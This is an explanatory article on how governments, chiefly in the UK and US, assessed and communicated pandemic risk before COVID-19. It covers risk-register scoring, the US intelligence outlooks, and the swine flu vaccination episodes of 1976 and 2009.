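# Pandemic warnings in government foresight and risk registers before COVID-19

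## How governments assess and rank the risk of a pandemic

A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads worldwide or over a very wide area and usually infects a large number of people. For two decades before COVID-19, intelligence agencies, health ministries, civil-emergency offices and international panels warned governments that a severe pandemic would probably come, and some gave numerical estimates of its likelihood and toll. Most governments were still badly prepared for COVID-19, which caused about 22 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years). Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, concludes that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone this one, although in 2019 people at home and abroad widely believed it was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

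### The kinds of official warning

Official warnings differ in how directly they reach people who can spend money on the problem. The least direct is the foresight report, an official study of possible developments ten or more years ahead, usually built on trends and scenarios. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the intelligence agencies, writes one about every four years. It includes a pandemic as one possible shock among many, and no department is required to respond. The annual threat assessment looks less far ahead. US intelligence chiefs present theirs to the intelligence committees of Congress, which oversee the intelligence agencies but do not run hospitals or mask stockpiles.

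A risk register is an official list of possible emergencies, each scored for likelihood and impact and assigned an owner. Until 2019 the UK Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat compiled two classified lists, one covering domestic emergencies over the next five years and the other covering national security risks over the next 20. It then merged them into a single National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 the government has also published an open version, the National Risk Register. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the latest edition and is intended for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. Each risk is owned by a single department, and before COVID-19 the health department owned pandemics. Hallett considers that arrangement unfit for an emergency that involves the whole of government, and wants the Cabinet Office to lead instead.

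Ownership of a risk does not bring a budget. A factsheet on the UK government's *National Security Risk Assessment* states that higher priority "does not automatically mean greater resources", because some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough.

Exercises are closer to practice. Officials spend one or more days acting out an invented outbreak, and the organisers write an after-action report with lessons for the bodies that took part. A good exercise produces a finding that officials can measure, such as a shortfall in ventilators, but somebody still has to act on it. Hallett found that the UK had learned too little from its exercises, and recommended that each government publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six. Expert panels sit outside government. Ministers or international bodies often convene them after an outbreak has gone badly,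 and their recommendations go to many governments at once, none of which is obliged to respond.

### From a disease to a square on a matrix

The UK's scoring method is unusually well documented, partly because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry had the power to compel the release of papers. These include the Cabinet Office guidance for the 2019 assessment, which the inquiry has published (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). To be listed, a natural hazard or accident needed roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance or more of happening in the next year, and had to be harmful enough to pose a major challenge for the government. The department responsible for the risk then wrote a scenario, with help from scientific advisers and outside experts, and filled in a spreadsheet covering deaths, casualties, economic cost, public outrage, and disruption to transport, food and health care. The secretariat scored the entries from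 zero to five and combined the scores into a single impact figure.

The guidance also discouraged including very similar scenarios. When two scenarios had similar consequences, officials could leave out the less likely one, which made it hard to include a second kind of pandemic alongside influenza.

The other axis is likelihood, which the UK government divides into five bands in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%, measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards. Each band is about five times the one before, so that very unequal risks fit on one chart, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The government rates a future pandemic as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%, the same ratings it gives a failure of the water infrastructure. It analyses slow-moving risks, such as climate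 change and the effects of AI, separately. Canada uses a similar method, described in Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, in which participants discuss each hazard and vote on its severity, while specialists assign likelihood from historical data.

Grouping risks into broad bands hides large differences between them. A 6% risk and a 24% risk fall in the same likelihood band, and even more detail is lost at the top of the impact scale. The UK Health Security Agency scores health threats by much the same method, and its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) gives the maximum fatality score to any toll above 5,000 deaths. An outbreak that kills 6,000 people therefore gets the same fatality score as one that kills 600,000.

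A risk's square on the matrix affected how officials planned for it. Under the 2019 guidance, risks in the red zone were likely to need their own plans, while those of limited or moderate impact got generic plans built around consequences that many emergencies share. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, argues that officials should base these decisions mainly on impact and give likelihood less weight. Hallett agrees. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Effort does have to be rationed, but likelihood is a poor basis for doing so because it is often the least certain number in the assessment.

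A reasonable worst-case scenario is a severe but plausible version of a risk that leaves out the most extreme possibilities. Planners use it to decide how many beds or masks they might need. It is not a forecast, and nobody expects it to come true in detail. The 2026 pandemic scenario has half the population falling ill, and the UK government adds that the real share could be higher or lower. Hallett recounts that Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, was already uneasy that readers might take such a scenario for a prediction. Readers can also wrongly assume that the one scenario described is the only way a pandemic could unfold.

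### How likely was a pandemic?

For influenza, history gives a rough answer. Between 1918 and 2019 there were four pandemics that everyone counts (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009) and a fifth, in 1977, that some people count. Over those 101 years:

- yearly rate: 4 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.04, or 5 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.05
- chance of at least one in *t* years: 1 − e^(−rate × *t*)
- over five years: 1 − e^(−0.20) ≈ 18%, or 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

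The same formula gives a chance of 55% to 63% over 20 years. British officials used a simpler calculation in their briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018. They estimated the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, based on the three pandemics of the 20th century. That comes to about 14% over five years.

The formula assumes that pandemics arrive independently of one another, so a long gap does not change the chance of another. The gaps between the four pandemics were 39, 11 and 41 years, which do not look regular. The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is harder to defend. Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, the inquiry's expert witnesses on disease surveillance, said that the chance of a new pathogen jumping from animals to people had risen in recent decades, and that urbanisation and globalisation help it to spread. If they are right, the average rate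 over the past century is lower than the current rate.

Whether to count the 1977 H1N1 influenza pandemic depends on the purpose of the count. Hallett's table of past pandemics lists the virus as not having come from animals, so it is poor evidence of how often new strains pass from animals to humans. However, it killed about 700,000 people. The officials who counted three pandemics in the 20th century evidently left it out. UKHSA counts four in the last 100 years, which is correct as of 2026 only if the count includes 1977 or goes back to 1918.

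The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four events. A standard 95% confidence interval around it puts the five-year chance between about 5% and 40%.

The larger problem is that the 18% to 22% is the chance of any influenza pandemic, including one as mild as that of 2009. Hancock's briefing gave a 3% annual chance alongside a worst case of 750,000 deaths, but none of the three pandemics on which the 3% is based killed more than 228,000 people in the UK, though the population was smaller then. Only one pandemic between 1918 and 2019 killed more than 200,000 people there, which implies a chance of about 1% a year, or 5% in five years. A single dot on a matrix cannot show that a fairly mild pandemic was much more likely than a catastrophic one.

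### What past outbreaks looked like

The figures below come from Hallett and are approximate. The case fatality ratio is the share of diagnosed cases that end in death.

| Outbreak | Pathogen | Deaths worldwide | Deaths in the UK | Case fatality ratio | Widespread infection without symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–20, "Spanish flu" | Influenza H1N1 | 50 million | 228,000 | 2.5–10% | Yes |
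| 1957–59, "Asian flu" | Influenza H2N2 | 1.1 million | 5,000 | 0.017–0.1% | Yes |
| 1968–70, "Hong Kong flu" | Influenza H3N2 | 2 million | 37,500 | 0.1–0.2% | Yes |
| 2002–03, SARS | Coronavirus | 774 | 0 | 9.6% | No |
| 2009–10, "swine flu" | Influenza H1N1 | 284,000 | 457 | 0.01–0.02% | Yes |
| 2012 onwards, MERS | Coronavirus | 866 | 3 | 34.3% | Not at first; more reports later |
| 2013–16, Ebola | Ebola virus | 11,310 | 0 | 62.9% | No |
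| 2019 onwards, COVID-19 | Coronavirus | 22 million | 225,668 | 0.67–1.18% (of all infections) | Yes |

The COVID-19 ratio in the table divides deaths by all infections, diagnosed or not, so it is lower than a true case fatality ratio would be. For Ebola, 11,310 deaths among 28,616 cases is about 40%; the higher figure in the table probably excludes patients with no recorded outcome.

A disease's fatality rate is a poor predictor of its death toll. SARS killed almost one in ten patients but fewer than 800 people in total, because patients were plainly ill by the time they were most infectious, so hospitals could find and isolate them. COVID-19 was roughly a tenth as lethal but killed about 28,000 times as many people.

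The table also shows a weakness in the base-rate method. By 2019 there had been no confirmed coronavirus pandemic, though the "Russian flu" of 1889 may have been one, so a rate calculated from past coronavirus pandemics was zero or close to it. Planners did have evidence from near misses, as two dangerous new coronaviruses had emerged within ten years of each other. Whitworth told the inquiry that before 2020 a coronavirus pandemic was a "reasonable bet".

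### Why influenza and coronaviruses need different plans

Both kinds of virus spread through the air and tend to begin with a cough and a fever. A plan for one largely works for the other in managing hospital beds, staff absence and burials, but not in stopping the spread.

Part of the reason is incubation, the time between infection and symptoms, which is about two days for influenza and was about five for the original strain of COVID-19, though occasionally as long as two weeks. Many of an influenza patient's contacts are already infecting others by the time a tracer rings them, so planners have relied on drugs, vaccines and caring for the sick. A longer incubation period can give tracers time to find and quarantine contacts before they infect others, provided that laboratories can test quickly and in bulk. If people without symptoms also spread the disease, as they did with COVID-19 but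 not with SARS, testing only the visibly ill will miss much of the spread. Hallett singles out the UK's lack of a system to test, trace and isolate that could be expanded in an emergency.

Influenza and coronaviruses also differ in the medical tools available against them. Manufacturers make a new influenza vaccine every year and can adapt it to a new strain, although that takes months. The UK stockpiles influenza antivirals, and rapid tests are available. In 2019 no human coronavirus had a licensed vaccine or a proven antiviral, and nobody could design a test for a new one until scientists had sequenced its genome. A government facing such a virus has to slow its spread with quarantine, protective equipment and distancing while scientists develop tests, drugs and vaccines.

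UKHSA now keeps separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics. In the influenza scenario, 33.5 million people in the UK fall ill over two years and 4% of them, about 1.3 million, need hospital care. A quarter of those patients need critical care. In the coronavirus scenario, there are 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year, and a vaccine takes around three months to develop and begin to roll out. The agency wrote no scenario for Disease X, a pathogen not yet known to infect people that could cause a pandemic. It judged its method unsuited to an entirely hypothetical threat and expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios. The national register uses nearly the same method, but a month later it included Disease X in its pandemic entry, which it scored as catastrophic with a 5–25% chance.

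### Judging a warning

A correct warning can still be of little use, so it helps to ask how specific each one was, who was responsible for acting on it, and what changed because of it. A minister can't work out what to buy from "a pandemic is likely", but can from a named type of virus, a number of patients and a shortfall in tests. A warning is also more useful when addressed to a department with a budget and a deadline than when addressed to the world. Whitworth and Hammer told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to have been fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on this scale, and Hallett accepts that, so the standard for judging what changed should not be perfection. A stock of masks, a law, a laboratory contract or a trained team counts as change, but a new edition of the same document does not, nor does anything that would have happened anyway.

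## Pandemics in US intelligence outlooks, 2000 to 2019

US intelligence analysts wrote about pandemics repeatedly in the two decades before COVID-19. They described the possible effects of a pandemic, sometimes in detail, but gave no numerical probability that one would occur. They generally wrote for presidents and Congress, not for the departments that would have to buy masks or equip laboratories. The National Intelligence Council produced most of this work, and the first pandemic it covered at length was AIDS.

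### AIDS first, influenza second

A National Intelligence Estimate is the intelligence agencies' formal joint judgement on a subject, so it carries more weight than a foresight report. In January 2000 the council released an unclassified version of one on infectious disease, *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States*. Most of its 60 or so pages concern AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria and the damage they were doing in poorer countries. The warning of an influenza pandemic takes up little more than a bullet point in the summary and a paragraph near the end. In both places the council reported that epidemiologists generally agreed it was "not a question of whether, but when" the next killer pandemic would come. This statement didn't indicate how soon, since it would be equally true of an event expected once a decade or once a century.

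The later paragraph includes estimates by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, of about 97,000 American deaths if influenza infected 15% of the population and 227,000 if it infected 35%. Both estimates imply roughly one death for every 420 people infected, a higher rate than in the 1968 pandemic but much lower than in the COVID-19 pandemic. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, over four times the higher estimate.

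The council also reported the US Institute of Medicine's view that the next major threat might be a pathogen nobody had yet recognised, but it made little use of the idea. It set out three scenarios for the 20 years to January 2020. In the one it thought most likely, infectious disease would get worse for a decade and then slowly ease, "barring the appearance of a deadly and highly infectious new disease". The forecast thus excluded a pandemic like COVID-19.

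Washington's response also focused on AIDS. In April 2000, the *Washington Post* reported that the Clinton administration had formally determined HIV/AIDS to be a threat to national security (University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center, 2000). In January 2001, David Gordon, who had overseen the estimate, told American ambassadors in Nairobi that there was a strong case for calling AIDS the most serious health threat in recorded history, according to a State Department text, *AIDS May Be Most Serious Health Threat in Recorded History* (2001). It was reasonable to put AIDS ahead of pandemic influenza, because AIDS had killed about 2.3 million people in 1998 and was spreading, while an influenza pandemic was still hypothetical.

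The council has published its main foresight report, *Global Trends*, since 1997. The December 2004 edition looked ahead to 2020. In *When US Intel Predicted a Future 2020, 'Pandemic' Got Short Rift* (2021), the intelligence news site Code and Dagger found that the edition discussed pandemics in only one short passage, about things that might derail globalisation. The council wrote that some experts believed a new pandemic was only a matter of time. It expected a pandemic to be devastating in the megacities of Africa and Asia, and to endanger globalisation if millions died in several major countries and travel and trade stopped for long. Much of this happened in the COVID-19 pandemic, although some of the worst early outbreaks were in rich places with good hospitals, such as northern Italy and New York.

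The council then offered reassurance that international surveillance and control were getting better at containing disease, citing the response to SARS. But it credited the system with a success that was due in good part to SARS being unusually easy to contain.

### The 2008 page against COVID-19

The passage that drew the most attention in 2020 was *Potential Emergence of a Global Pandemic*, a single page in *Global Trends 2025*, which the council published in November 2008. It begins with the emergence of a new, highly transmissible and virulent respiratory illness for which there are no adequate countermeasures. The rest of the page is conditional, describing how a pandemic might unfold if such a disease emerges by 2025.

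| What the council wrote in 2008 | What happened with COVID-19 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It would probably start in a densely populated area where people live close to livestock, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia | The first known cases were in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people. Whether the virus came from market animals or a laboratory is still in dispute | Right about the country; the route is unsettled |
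| Poor health monitoring would prevent early identification, and laboratory confirmation might take weeks | Doctors noticed a cluster in late December 2019, and Chinese scientists had published the genome by 11 January. Officials confirmed spread between people only on 20 January | Right about the delay, partly wrong about the cause |
| Clusters would begin to appear in towns and cities in Southeast Asia | Thailand reported the first case outside China, but the first large outbreaks abroad were in South Korea, Iran and Italy | Mostly wrong |
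| Travellers with mild symptoms or none could carry it to other continents despite travel limits | They did, and every inhabited continent had cases by the end of February 2020 | Right |
| New waves would come every few months | Most countries had several waves between 2020 and 2022 | Right |
| There would be no effective vaccine and almost no immunity | This held for most of the first year. Britain and the United States authorised vaccines in December 2020 | Right at first |
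| Avian influenza strains such as H5N1 were likely candidates; the SARS coronavirus and other influenza strains also had the potential | The cause was a coronavirus related to the SARS virus | Wrong favourite, but on the list |
| Tension and conflict would become more likely as states tried to control movement | Governments closed borders and competed for masks and vaccines, without going to war over them | Partly right |
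| At worst, a third of the world would fall ill and hundreds of millions would die | About 22 million people died | Far too high |

The mistakes about avian influenza and about deaths are connected. By 2008 H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, so a pandemic strain descended from it might have been extremely lethal. A third of the world's population was then about 2.2 billion people, so 200 million deaths among them, the lowest number that "hundreds of millions" allows, would mean a fatality ratio of about 9%. That is close to the ratio for SARS and roughly ten times the ratio for COVID-19. The council called this a worst case, and a milder outcome doesn't make a worst case wrong. Still, the tens of millions of American deaths imagined in 2008 were about a hundred times the CDC figures of 2000, and a planner comparing the two would have found no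 indication of which was more likely.

The 2008 page's correct predictions are less surprising given what specialists already knew. SARS had started in southern China, officials there had been slow to disclose it, and air travellers had carried it abroad. Specialists also knew that influenza spreads through people without symptoms, comes in waves and spreads faster than vaccines can be produced. The page combines the geography of SARS with the transmission of influenza, and COVID-19 turned out to be caused by a coronavirus that spread in some ways like influenza. The page made good use of expert knowledge, but writing it took no special foresight about coronaviruses.

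Swine flu, not COVID-19, was the first pandemic after the page was published. It appeared five months later, in 2009. The council had allowed for "other influenza strains", but health authorities first detected swine flu in North America and it was mild, so the page matched that pandemic poorly on both place and severity.

### From a "black swan" to the pandemic of 2023

*Global Trends 2030* (2012) considered an easily transmissible new respiratory pathogen that kills or incapacitates more than 1% of its victims. The council wrote that nobody could predict which pathogen would spread to people next, or when or where. According to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, the council believed such a respiratory pathogen would cause the most disruptive kind of pandemic and could cause deaths in every part of the world, probably within six months. This describes the scale of COVID-19 well.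 The disease killed about 1% of the people it infected and incapacitated more, and six months after China reported the first cluster, about half a million deaths had been confirmed across every inhabited continent.

The council put this passage among its "black swans", meaning rare and disruptive events that are hard to foresee. Business Insider's *6 disastrous 'black swan' events that could happen by 2030*, which is drawn from the report, lists a severe pandemic first, ahead of rapid climate change and the collapse of the euro. So the subject had risen in prominence since 2004. But the label understated the odds. At the historical rate of four influenza pandemics in 101 years, the chance of at least one in the 18 years to 2030 was about 51%. Even if only 1918 counts as severe enough, the chance was about 16%.

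The next edition, *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* (2017), includes a pandemic in "Islands", one of its three scenarios, in which countries turn inward. An imaginary economist, looking back 20 years after the 2008 financial crisis, gives nine reasons for slower growth and the retreat of globalisation. The last is "the global pandemic of 2023", which reduces travel as governments try to contain it, and so slows trade and lowers productivity.

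The economist says nothing else about the pandemic and doesn't mention a pathogen, a death toll or hospitals. The council followed each scenario with a page on its implications. For "Islands" it recommended research, education, job retraining and suitable tax and immigration policies, but nothing on disease. The scenario used the pandemic to help explain a weak world economy and offered health officials no guidance on how to prepare for one.

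The report's pandemic scenario missed the true date by three years, which is less impressive when read alongside its other scenarios. A mock news story has Mexico banning private drones in May 2019 after a fifth assassination attempt, which did not happen. Another scenario has India and Pakistan fighting a war in 2028 that includes the first use of a nuclear weapon since 1945. The council explained that good scenarios are "far more art than science" and that none of the outcomes was predetermined. When a report includes enough imagined events, some will come close to the truth, and readers will remember those.

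### The annual threat assessments

The annual threat assessments were somewhat more specific about pandemics than *Global Trends* and made it clearer that influenza was not the only threat. In March 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, gave senators the same 1% threshold and six-month estimate as *Global Trends 2030* and told them the threat was not hypothetical. He mentioned SARS and a similar new coronavirus, later named MERS, found in people who had been in Saudi Arabia. The 2018 assessment listed MERS and two strains of avian influenza as having pandemic potential if they came to spread efficiently between people.

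On 29 January 2019, Daniel Coats presented the last assessment before COVID-19. He said that the United States and the world would remain vulnerable to the next influenza pandemic or large outbreak of a contagious disease, which could cause massive death and disability and severely affect the world economy. He expected outbreaks to become more frequent and doubted that recent improvements in health security would be enough. The warning was clear, but it took up only a few paragraphs under "human security", the last of the global threats, after cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and organised crime. Coats gave no probability and did not say what the country lacked.

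Mathew Burrows compiled the assessments from 2005 to 2012 and was principal author of three editions of *Global Trends*. In *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community's latest reports*, Burrows (2021) describes the format as a laundry list with little room to explore how one threat worsens another. Terrorism and weapons proliferation ranked highest then, although health did appear. Several of the directors he worked for regretted that the hearings led to no wider discussion, because members of Congress asked about their favourite issues or tried to catch the director out. By custom, the assessments also barely cover American capabilities, which Burrows calls the business of policymakers. The people who described the danger therefore did not say how many ventilators or tests the country lacked. The administration postponed the next hearing, due on 12 February 2020, without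 giving a reason.

### Were the reports prescient?

In 2020 many people thought the 2008 scenario had predicted COVID-19. Stanford University's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center called it "woefully accurate" in *APARC Fellow Thomas Fingar on the U.S. Intelligence Report* (2020), under a headline describing it as a warning of a coronavirus pandemic. The article quotes the scenario at length but omits the sentences on H5N1 and the worst-case death toll, which makes it read like an account of COVID-19 written 12 years early. The full text is a sound general description of a respiratory pandemic, written mainly with influenza in mind.

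Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council in 2008 and oversaw the report, does not claim to have predicted anything. He told the Stanford centre that the aim was to make policymakers think "beyond tomorrow", past the end of their own administration, and work out how to strengthen good trends and soften bad ones. This matches the 2008 chairman's letter in the council's *NIC 2025 project*, which states that the report was not meant as "an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing". Fingar credited the report's precision to the specialists the council had consulted inside and outside government.

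If the page was meant to stimulate planning, as Fingar said, its usefulness to planners matters more than its accuracy, and it was of little use to them. It named no department and estimated no need for beds, tests or protective equipment. The only countermeasures it discussed were influenza vaccines. It also could not have prompted the main federal effort of the period, because the government had already begun planning for pandemic influenza in 2005.

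Code and Dagger argues that pandemics got so little space that only someone looking for them after the event would notice them. This is largely correct for *Global Trends*. The 2008 edition is about 120 pages long, and its pandemic page comes near the end of the National Intelligence Council's list of about two dozen text boxes, after "End of Ideology?". The 2012 edition is a partial exception, but it's doubtful that more space would have helped much. Burrows recalls that he and his colleagues deliberately opened the 2004 edition with China and India and moved terrorism to the back, because they thought the government was neglecting Asia. Asia still did not get the attention they had hoped for.

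In *Global Trends 2040* (2021), the council criticized its own earlier editions, which had forecast new diseases and even described imaginary pandemics but lacked "a full picture" of how disruptive one could be. Since the 2008 edition had imagined far too many deaths, the council must have meant other kinds of disruption. Earlier editions had barely explored how a disease that killed around 1% of those infected could close schools, offices and borders and upset politics for years. Burrows thought the new edition repeated the fault. Its five scenarios mostly depended on relations between China and the West, and he wished it had traced the consequences of a single global challenge, such as another pandemic, much further.

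### The end of *Global Trends*

*Global Trends* had no 2025 edition. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that wrote the report, and cancelled the edition it had drafted. In a *Fact Sheet*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. It said Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote political views that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

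The fact sheet gives no example of a broken standard, so the charge is hard to assess. Disagreeing with a president's priorities is not in itself bad analysis, and a long-range report that always agreed with them would be of little use. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its staff offensive, as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials told *The New York Times* that the real problem was the report's treatment of climate change, which got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels. Neither account is conclusive, because Sullivan was defending colleagues and the other officials were unnamed.

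Reviving the National Intelligence Council's Global Trends series would take time. The 2017 edition took two years and involved about 2,500 people in 36 countries and territories. The council writes each edition for policymakers early in a presidential term, so it has to do most of the work during the previous term.

In the same reorganisation, ODNI also cut back its National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, saying that "taking action to address global health issues falls well outside of ODNI's core mission". However, the threat assessments and *Global Trends* had only ever given warnings. Some of that work was done outside the cancelled series, as in *Dynamics Shaping Global Health Security In the Next Decade* (2023), an intelligence report that ODNI later declassified. According to the fact sheet, the biosecurity centre's core functions go to the council and another part of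 ODNI.

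## The swine flu alarms of 1976 and 2009

Mentioning a pandemic in a foresight report costs a government almost nothing if none comes, but acting on a warning is expensive. Twice before COVID-19, governments acted and were then accused of overreacting. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived. In 2009 a pandemic did arrive, but it was far milder than the one European governments had bought vaccine for. People have often claimed since then that these false alarms weakened preparation for the next pandemic.

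### Fort Dix, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the CDC's laboratory reported that he and three others had swine flu. Further tests raised the total to 13 cases and suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. But investigators found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

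The new health secretary later asked two Harvard professors, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, to reconstruct what happened next. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that most of the CDC's vaccine advisers put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20% when they met on 10 March, but did not tell each other these numbers. Some may have had one low probability in mind for a pandemic and another for a pandemic being severe. If both were 2%, the chance of a severe pandemic would be 1 in 2,500.

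Officials left out the odds as they passed the warning up the hierarchy. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and reminded his readers of the 1918 pandemic. On 15 March David Mathews, the secretary responsible for health, met Sencer and then told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. Within five days, a risk that most of the advisers put at no more than one in five had become a forecast. President Gerald Ford was told that a pandemic was possible and its probability "unknown". On 24 March he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

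One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, but he got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, because immunity takes two weeks to develop after an injection and air travellers could spread the virus across the country faster than that. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have decided separately whether to order the vaccine and whether to use it. Manufacturers needed a quick order because they grow the vaccine in eggs and had to secure a supply, but nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate in the autumn. Leading sceptics told them that vaccination could have been planned and carried out within two months of a new outbreak, though that might have been too slow for a fast-moving pandemic. Still, a stockpile would have provided most of the protection without exposing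 anyone to side effects, and the case for waiting grew as months passed without another outbreak.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after their injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine. A CDC official explained that about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die just after a vaccination. This explanation might have convinced more people if he had given it beforehand.

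A real problem emerged in November, when a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Other cases followed. The syndrome appeared to be 11 times as common among vaccinated people as among others, but their risk of getting it was still only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government halted the vaccination programme on 16 December. By then doctors had found only one new human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

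Neustadt and Fineberg do not think Ford acted for electoral reasons. They blame specialists' overconfidence in theories based on little evidence, officials' eagerness to make their superiors "do right", and a failure to plan for changing course. One such theory was that pandemics came every 11 years, which made the next one due in 1979. In a historical review they cite, the gaps between definite pandemics ranged from 10 to 49 years. They conclude that it was reasonable to start making vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus, but a mistake to inject it without stronger evidence.

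### Britain, France and the pandemic of 2009

Before the H1N1 virus emerged in April 2009, British planners had prepared for a much worse pandemic of H5N1 avian influenza, with a worst case of 750,000 deaths. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked local planners to be able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks. On 16 July officials issued a reasonable worst-case estimate of 65,000 deaths from the new virus, and later reduced it. By March 2010 the official death count was 457.

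Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the response for the UK's four governments. England's chief medical officer had taken care to explain that the figure of 65,000 deaths was for planning, but *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010) recounts that many people thought the government was predicting that number. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* called the figure "far too pessimistic", which would be a fair criticism if it had been a forecast. But officials gave no probability for the figure, so nobody could check whether it was a sensible one to plan for.

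Some of the people Hine interviewed also objected to the arithmetic. The planners had chosen a pessimistic value for each input, such as the share of people falling ill and the share of patients dying, and then combined them. If three independent inputs each have a 1 in 10 chance of being that bad, the chance of all three being that bad is 1 in 1,000. Hine thought the phrase "reasonable worst case" made an extremely unlikely outcome sound fairly likely, and recommended reconsidering the phrase, which the UK government still uses.

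The vaccine orders followed from the same planning. In 2007 the UK had signed contracts that entitled it to up to 132 million doses once the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. On 11 May 2009 ministers decided to buy enough for everyone, before officials had set out the full options. The UK ordered 90 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline, whose contract had no break clause, and in April 2010 negotiated the delivery down to just under 35 million. The surplus arose partly because scientists had expected each person to need two doses, and trials did not show until October 2009 that one was enough.

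France had a larger surplus. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister, ordered 94 million doses for a population of about 64 million, and in January 2010 she cancelled 50 million of them. Fewer than six million people received the vaccine.

Williams (2010) reported in the magazine *Public Finance* that £654.75 million of the £1.2 billion the UK spent had gone on preparing for an influenza pandemic rather than responding to swine flu. This money paid for vaccine contracts and stockpiles of antivirals and equipment such as face masks. Hine considered the preparations good value and the response "proportionate and effective".

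The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, was much harsher. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, held an inquiry led by Paul Flynn, a British MP. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) criticised WHO as well as national and EU health authorities. In its resolution *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), passed that June, the Assembly complained of wasted money, unjustified fear and secretive decision-making, and found "overwhelming evidence that the seriousness of the pandemic was vastly overrated by WHO".

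The complaint about secrecy was justified, because WHO did not name the members of its emergency committee until the pandemic was over. The complaint about seriousness relies more on hindsight. In May and June 2009, when governments were deciding what to buy, nobody had reliable figures for how many people had caught the virus, so nobody could calculate how deadly it was. The virus killed about 284,000 people worldwide, and Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* argues that it was not as mild as many people came to believe.

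Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, made a better criticism. Inside Story reported their argument that WHO had dropped from its definition of a pandemic the requirement that it cause widespread and severe disease. WHO's alert phases measured how far a virus had spread, but the highest phase triggered contracts that governments had signed with a severe pandemic in mind. Fineberg later chaired WHO's own review, which reported in 2011. His committee found no evidence that drug companies had improperly influenced WHO. It faulted WHO for having no consistent measure of severity and concluded that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic.

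### Did the false alarms weaken later preparation?

Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that whenever the CDC promoted new preventive measures, people would accuse it of crying "wolf". They already had an example from 1978, when the Carter administration proposed federal money for influenza vaccination and some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that the proposal came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". Still, the proposal shows that the failure of the 1976 campaign had not ended the government's support for influenza vaccination. Federal pandemic planning grew greatly from 2005, and in 2009 the government ran another mass vaccination campaign, which reached about 80 million people. That year officials treated buying the vaccine and using it as separate decisions, as Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended.

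In Britain the 2009 alarm improved some kinds of preparation. When it began, most areas had no adequate plans for the highest death tolls, but by August every region could plan for 65,000 deaths. Hospitals arranged to double their critical care capacity. The government had also increased its antiviral stockpile from enough for 25% of the population to enough for 80%. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010) kept pandemic disease as the highest risk and stated that swine flu had not changed the probability of another pandemic. None of this suggests that officials had stopped believing in pandemics, although a register rating is weak evidence of what departments later spent.

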